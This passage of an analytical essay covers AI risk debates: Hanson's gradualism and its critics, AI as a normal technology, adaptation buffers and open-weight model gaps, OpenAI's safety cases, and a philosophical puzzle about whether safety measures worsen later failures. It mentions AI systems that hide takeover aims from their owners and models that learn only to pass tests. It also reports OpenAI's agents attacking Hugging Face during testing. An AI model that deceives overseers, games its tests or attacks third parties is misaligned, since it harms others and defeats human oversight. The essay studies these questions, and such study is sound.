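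The story shows how gradual change could prevent later correction, which is an extreme form of Collingridge's dilemma. Atlanteans survive every step and probably profit from it, so they never have a disaster to investigate. By the time they want to reverse course, they depend on the Europeans to run the courts and make the weapons. The story doesn't show that AIs would side with each other, because the Europeans arrived with a language and loyalties of their own, whereas developers try to choose their systems' goals.

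Competition also corrects mistakes only if the competitors make different ones. Suppose ten AI systems guard a country's power grid, each has a 5% chance of a hidden fault, and the grid fails only if all ten are faulty. The chance that all ten are faulty is almost zero if the faults are independent, but 5% if the systems are copies of one model. The critic expected AIs to share faults in a similar way, because many may be copies of the same model or trained in similar ways. They might then have similar aims, as well as the shared blind spots that make copies poor reviewers of one another's research.

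### Whether anyone would notice in time

Hanson restated his position in 2023. He expected a transition to an economy dominated by AI to last about ten years, based on how long earlier economic transitions took, and thought this would leave plenty of time for ordinary software testing to find alignment problems. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* (2023) disputes this method. It argues that the speed of past economic transitions would not help us predict whether humanity would survive a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York, and that we would have to work out what the bomb does. The essay also objects to comparing AI with organisations, because future AI might exceed a large firm by much more than the firm exceeds one person.

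Hanson, who appears to have joined the discussion, answered that critics kept assuming what they needed to explain. He said a superintelligent system might well deceive its owners, but it would first have to grow, and its owners would be watching while it was still weak.

A commenter replied that developers could easily miss it. In early 2023 they had no good measure of a model's dangerous qualities, and no switch to stop training automatically if such a measure rose too high. Even with a working switch, managers might see a promising model that seemed to behave well and carry on. If they stopped to investigate, impatient employees might take the new design to a rival. Hanson pointed out that firms track revenue closely and would investigate if unhappy customers started leaving. But a system that meant to take over would have no reason to annoy customers beforehand, so tracking revenue would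 not reveal the danger.

Developers test for dangerous abilities much more than they did in 2023. But in July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked another company during one of those tests, and OpenAI took days to realise that its agents were responsible. Hanson could answer that the harm was small, the victim noticed, and OpenAI changed its practices, much as he would have predicted.

History also complicates the analogy with organisations. *My AI vibes are shifting*, a more recent post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks why Tesla doesn't have an army, and notes that no company has replaced the East India Company since its fall. Governments eventually brought the Company under control, but by then it had ruled large parts of India for about a century, and the people it governed had little say in when governments acted.

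Some of the disagreement is about what needs correcting. Hanson notes that every generation has lost control of the world to its successors, whose values it might not have liked. He considers this problem both hard to solve and "not obviously worth solving". Waiting to see what AI descendants are like is an option for people who would accept descendants with strange values, but not for people who would consider the same future a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

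### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a newer version of the case for adaptation in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing a capability, building products with it, and getting people to change how they work. The last step is slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because hospitals and banks want evidence that a system is reliable before they depend on it. They therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, which would leave time to find faults in less important uses first.

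Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that safety depends mainly on giving AI the right goals. Companies already control unreliable machines and people with audits, restricted access, monitoring and systems that shut down safely, and they could use the same methods on AI. Narayanan and Kapoor favor policies that build resilience over those that keep AI in a few hands, partly because a handful of heavily guarded systems would create single points of failure.

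The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* adds that exceptional controls take an unusually large amount of money and effort. To stop the spread of nuclear weapons, governments have needed a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Even these measures were feasible only because a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is hard to make and possible to track.

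Slow adoption protects well against harm that comes through customers. It protects much less against harm from inside an AI company, where developers can use a new model in their own research long before hospitals start using it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without needing anyone to adopt them first. If AI becomes dangerous while it is helping to build its successor, it will not matter that the rest of the economy needs decades to adopt it.

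Other advocates of adaptation want to prepare for harm before it arrives. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability once it has spread to a given extent. They recommend it as a complement to restrictions, which block good uses along with bad ones and become harder to enforce as more developers appear. For example, a bank can reduce the harm from voice-cloning fraud without controlling who has the software. It can stop accepting a customer's voice as a password, train its staff to call back on a known number before they transfer money, and compensate the victims it fails to protect.

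### Adaptation buffers

The time available for such preparations depends on how fast a capability spreads. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls this time an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. It starts when people can clearly foresee what a capability will let criminals do, and ends when criminals can get it. Toner thinks a permanent ban on access would fail because the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls so quickly. A capability that needs a world-class computing centre today may run on a good gaming computer in a couple of years. She compares this to a world in which bombs needed less and less uranium, until anyone with a large enough garden came under suspicion.

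A buffer ends when somebody releases an "open-weight" model, one whose parameters anyone can download, with the same ability. Epoch AI, an organisation that measures AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open model and found the most recent date on which no closed model had been significantly better. This method favours open models, because one counted as having caught up if it scored higher in as few as 5% of the recalculations Epoch ran to allow for uncertainty in the scores. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the gap was six months.

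Suppose a closed model appears that can break into hospital computers, and defenders need one month to understand the method, two to build a defence, and 12 to install it in most hospitals. Adapting would then take 15 months.

| When defenders start | Buffer | Time hospitals are exposed |
|---|---|---|
| When the closed model appears, with open models four months behind | 4 months | 11 months |
| The same, with open models six months behind | 6 months | 9 months |
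| A year earlier, thanks to a good forecast, with open models four months behind | 16 months | None |

Forecasting therefore helps most in this example, and Toner recommends it along with modest delays in releasing open models. Defenders can start some work, such as replacing obsolete hospital software or stockpiling protective equipment, without an exact forecast. Toner thought the buffer had already begun for AI that could help beginners make known pathogens. Even the first COVID-19 vaccine took nearly three times as long as Epoch's four-month gap.

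The true gap may be longer than four months. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, and *How far behind are open models?* concludes that the gap is almost twice what public tests show. On the other hand, Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, warns that such comparisons use simple, standard setups instead of the software that models are trained to work with. Companies also keep some of their best models private. For hacking, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a gap of six to seven months in October 2026. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten.

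Much like Toner, the institute (AISI) treats the gap as "preparation time" for defenders. It says two closed models released in April 2026 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. With a gap of four to seven months, open models would match them between August and November.

People disagree about whether defenders can use the time well. Clem Delangue heads Hugging Face, which used an open model to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. He argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. The two may be describing different defenders, since a software company can update all its servers in a day, while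 a hospital may have to test each change on machines that keep patients alive.

Toner says that none of this covers AI takeover. People have a lot of experience with the misuse of new tools, but none with machines more capable than themselves. A buffer exists because somebody trustworthy has the dangerous ability before criminals do. If the most advanced system is itself the danger, the threat begins with the first system that has the ability, so there is no buffer unless the developer foresaw the danger. Toner is also pessimistic about misuse if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years.

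### OpenAI on learning from deployment

OpenAI has moved some way from proof in advance towards learning by experience. In a March 2025 statement on safety and alignment, it said it had once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive at a single moment, which is why it had been so cautious about GPT-2, a 2019 language model that is weak by today's standards. It now expected a series of gradually more useful systems. On that view, developers make the next system safe by releasing the current one and learning from what goes wrong. Hanson's position is similar and also assumes that AI won't advance in sudden leaps.

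By September 2026 OpenAI was calling for safety cases before frontier training runs continue. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Regulators of nuclear power stations and offshore oil platforms have long demanded them, because a serious accident there would do too much harm for regulators to rely on learning from it.

The two positions are partly compatible, since developers can learn from small mistakes with the public and still be required to justify steps where a mistake could be large. But gradual deployment only helps developers learn about harm that happens after release, and the breaches of 2026 happened during testing and research. To catch such failures, developers have to look for them before release.

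Safety cases also depend partly on past experience. A case based on how the last model behaved relies on the next one failing in similar ways. Engineers can test a new oil platform against known storms, but nobody yet has a reliable test for whether a highly capable model has hidden aims. A regulator who required such a test would have to either stop training or accept a weaker argument.

### Whether preventing small failures makes the last one worse

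In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne ask whether preventing failures could do harm. They describe a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. It would be kinder to refuse, because the chalk won't prevent the fall but will let her climb higher first, and she may die instead of breaking a few bones.

Their argument about AI has the same shape:

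1. AI will certainly suffer a serious safety failure at some point. (They suggest counting only events that kill at least 10,000 people.)
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be.
3. Safety measures delay the first failure, so AI will be more powerful when it comes.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that they shouldn't make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and ask readers which premise is false. They don't extend the argument to sterile surgical instruments or aircraft maintenance checklists, since those precautions don't obviously make the next failure more dangerous.

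An optimist would reject the first premise and say that safety can improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that every precaution depends on fallible people and devices, and that safety gets harder to improve as it approaches perfection, much as the centre of a dartboard is harder to hit than the board. Causing damage doesn't require that precision. If AI helps with both safety and harm, one brief period in which harm is ahead could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

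Other people would accept that a failure is coming and try to soften it, as a net would soften the climber's fall. Cappelen and colleagues think this approach faces the same difficulties, but they admit that some measures both make failure less likely and soften it. Handles fixed to the rock would make the climber less likely to fall and give her something to grab if she did, so she might be better off using them even if she ended up higher.

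A third objection is that later failures matter as well as the first. In their example, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. You clearly should save it, even though the first successful attack will then be larger. They reply that nobody can be sure the later disasters will happen anyway, and that losing the village might lead the town to protect itself.

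That reply concedes that the argument depends on how people react to the small failure. Suppose a small failure would kill 10,000 people and a later one a million. Let *q* be the chance that the small failure frightens people into preventing the large one, and *s* the chance that safety measures prevent both. If the measures don't work, assume that they prevent only the small failure. The expected deaths are then

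without safety measures: 10,000 + (1 − *q*) × 1,000,000

with safety measures: (1 − *s*) × 1,000,000.

Safety measures are better if *s* is greater than *q* − 0.01, so the small failure is preferable only if its chance of preventing the large one is more than one percentage point higher than theirs. If *s* is zero, as the first premise implies, a 2% chance of learning the lesson is enough to make the small failure preferable. If the measures have a 30% chance of working, the small failure must have a greater than 31% chance of preventing the large one.

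The cuts to pandemic budgets after COVID-19 suggest that *q* may not be high. Cappelen and colleagues argue that human and organisational bottlenecks limit how fast anyone can learn from an AI failure, which lowers *q* and so weakens their own conclusion. The climber analogy also fits AI imperfectly, because a climber who falls starts again from the ground, while a developer whose system fails still has the model, the computers and the knowledge of how to build the next one.

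A narrower, more convincing version of the worry is that the quick fixes a race encourages can remove the signs of a problem without fixing its cause. A model that has learnt only to pass its tests may look safe enough for a company to give it more power, and people no longer see the small failures they need to learn from by trial and error. A company can reduce this risk by keeping some of its tests out of training and by publishing failures before it fixes them.
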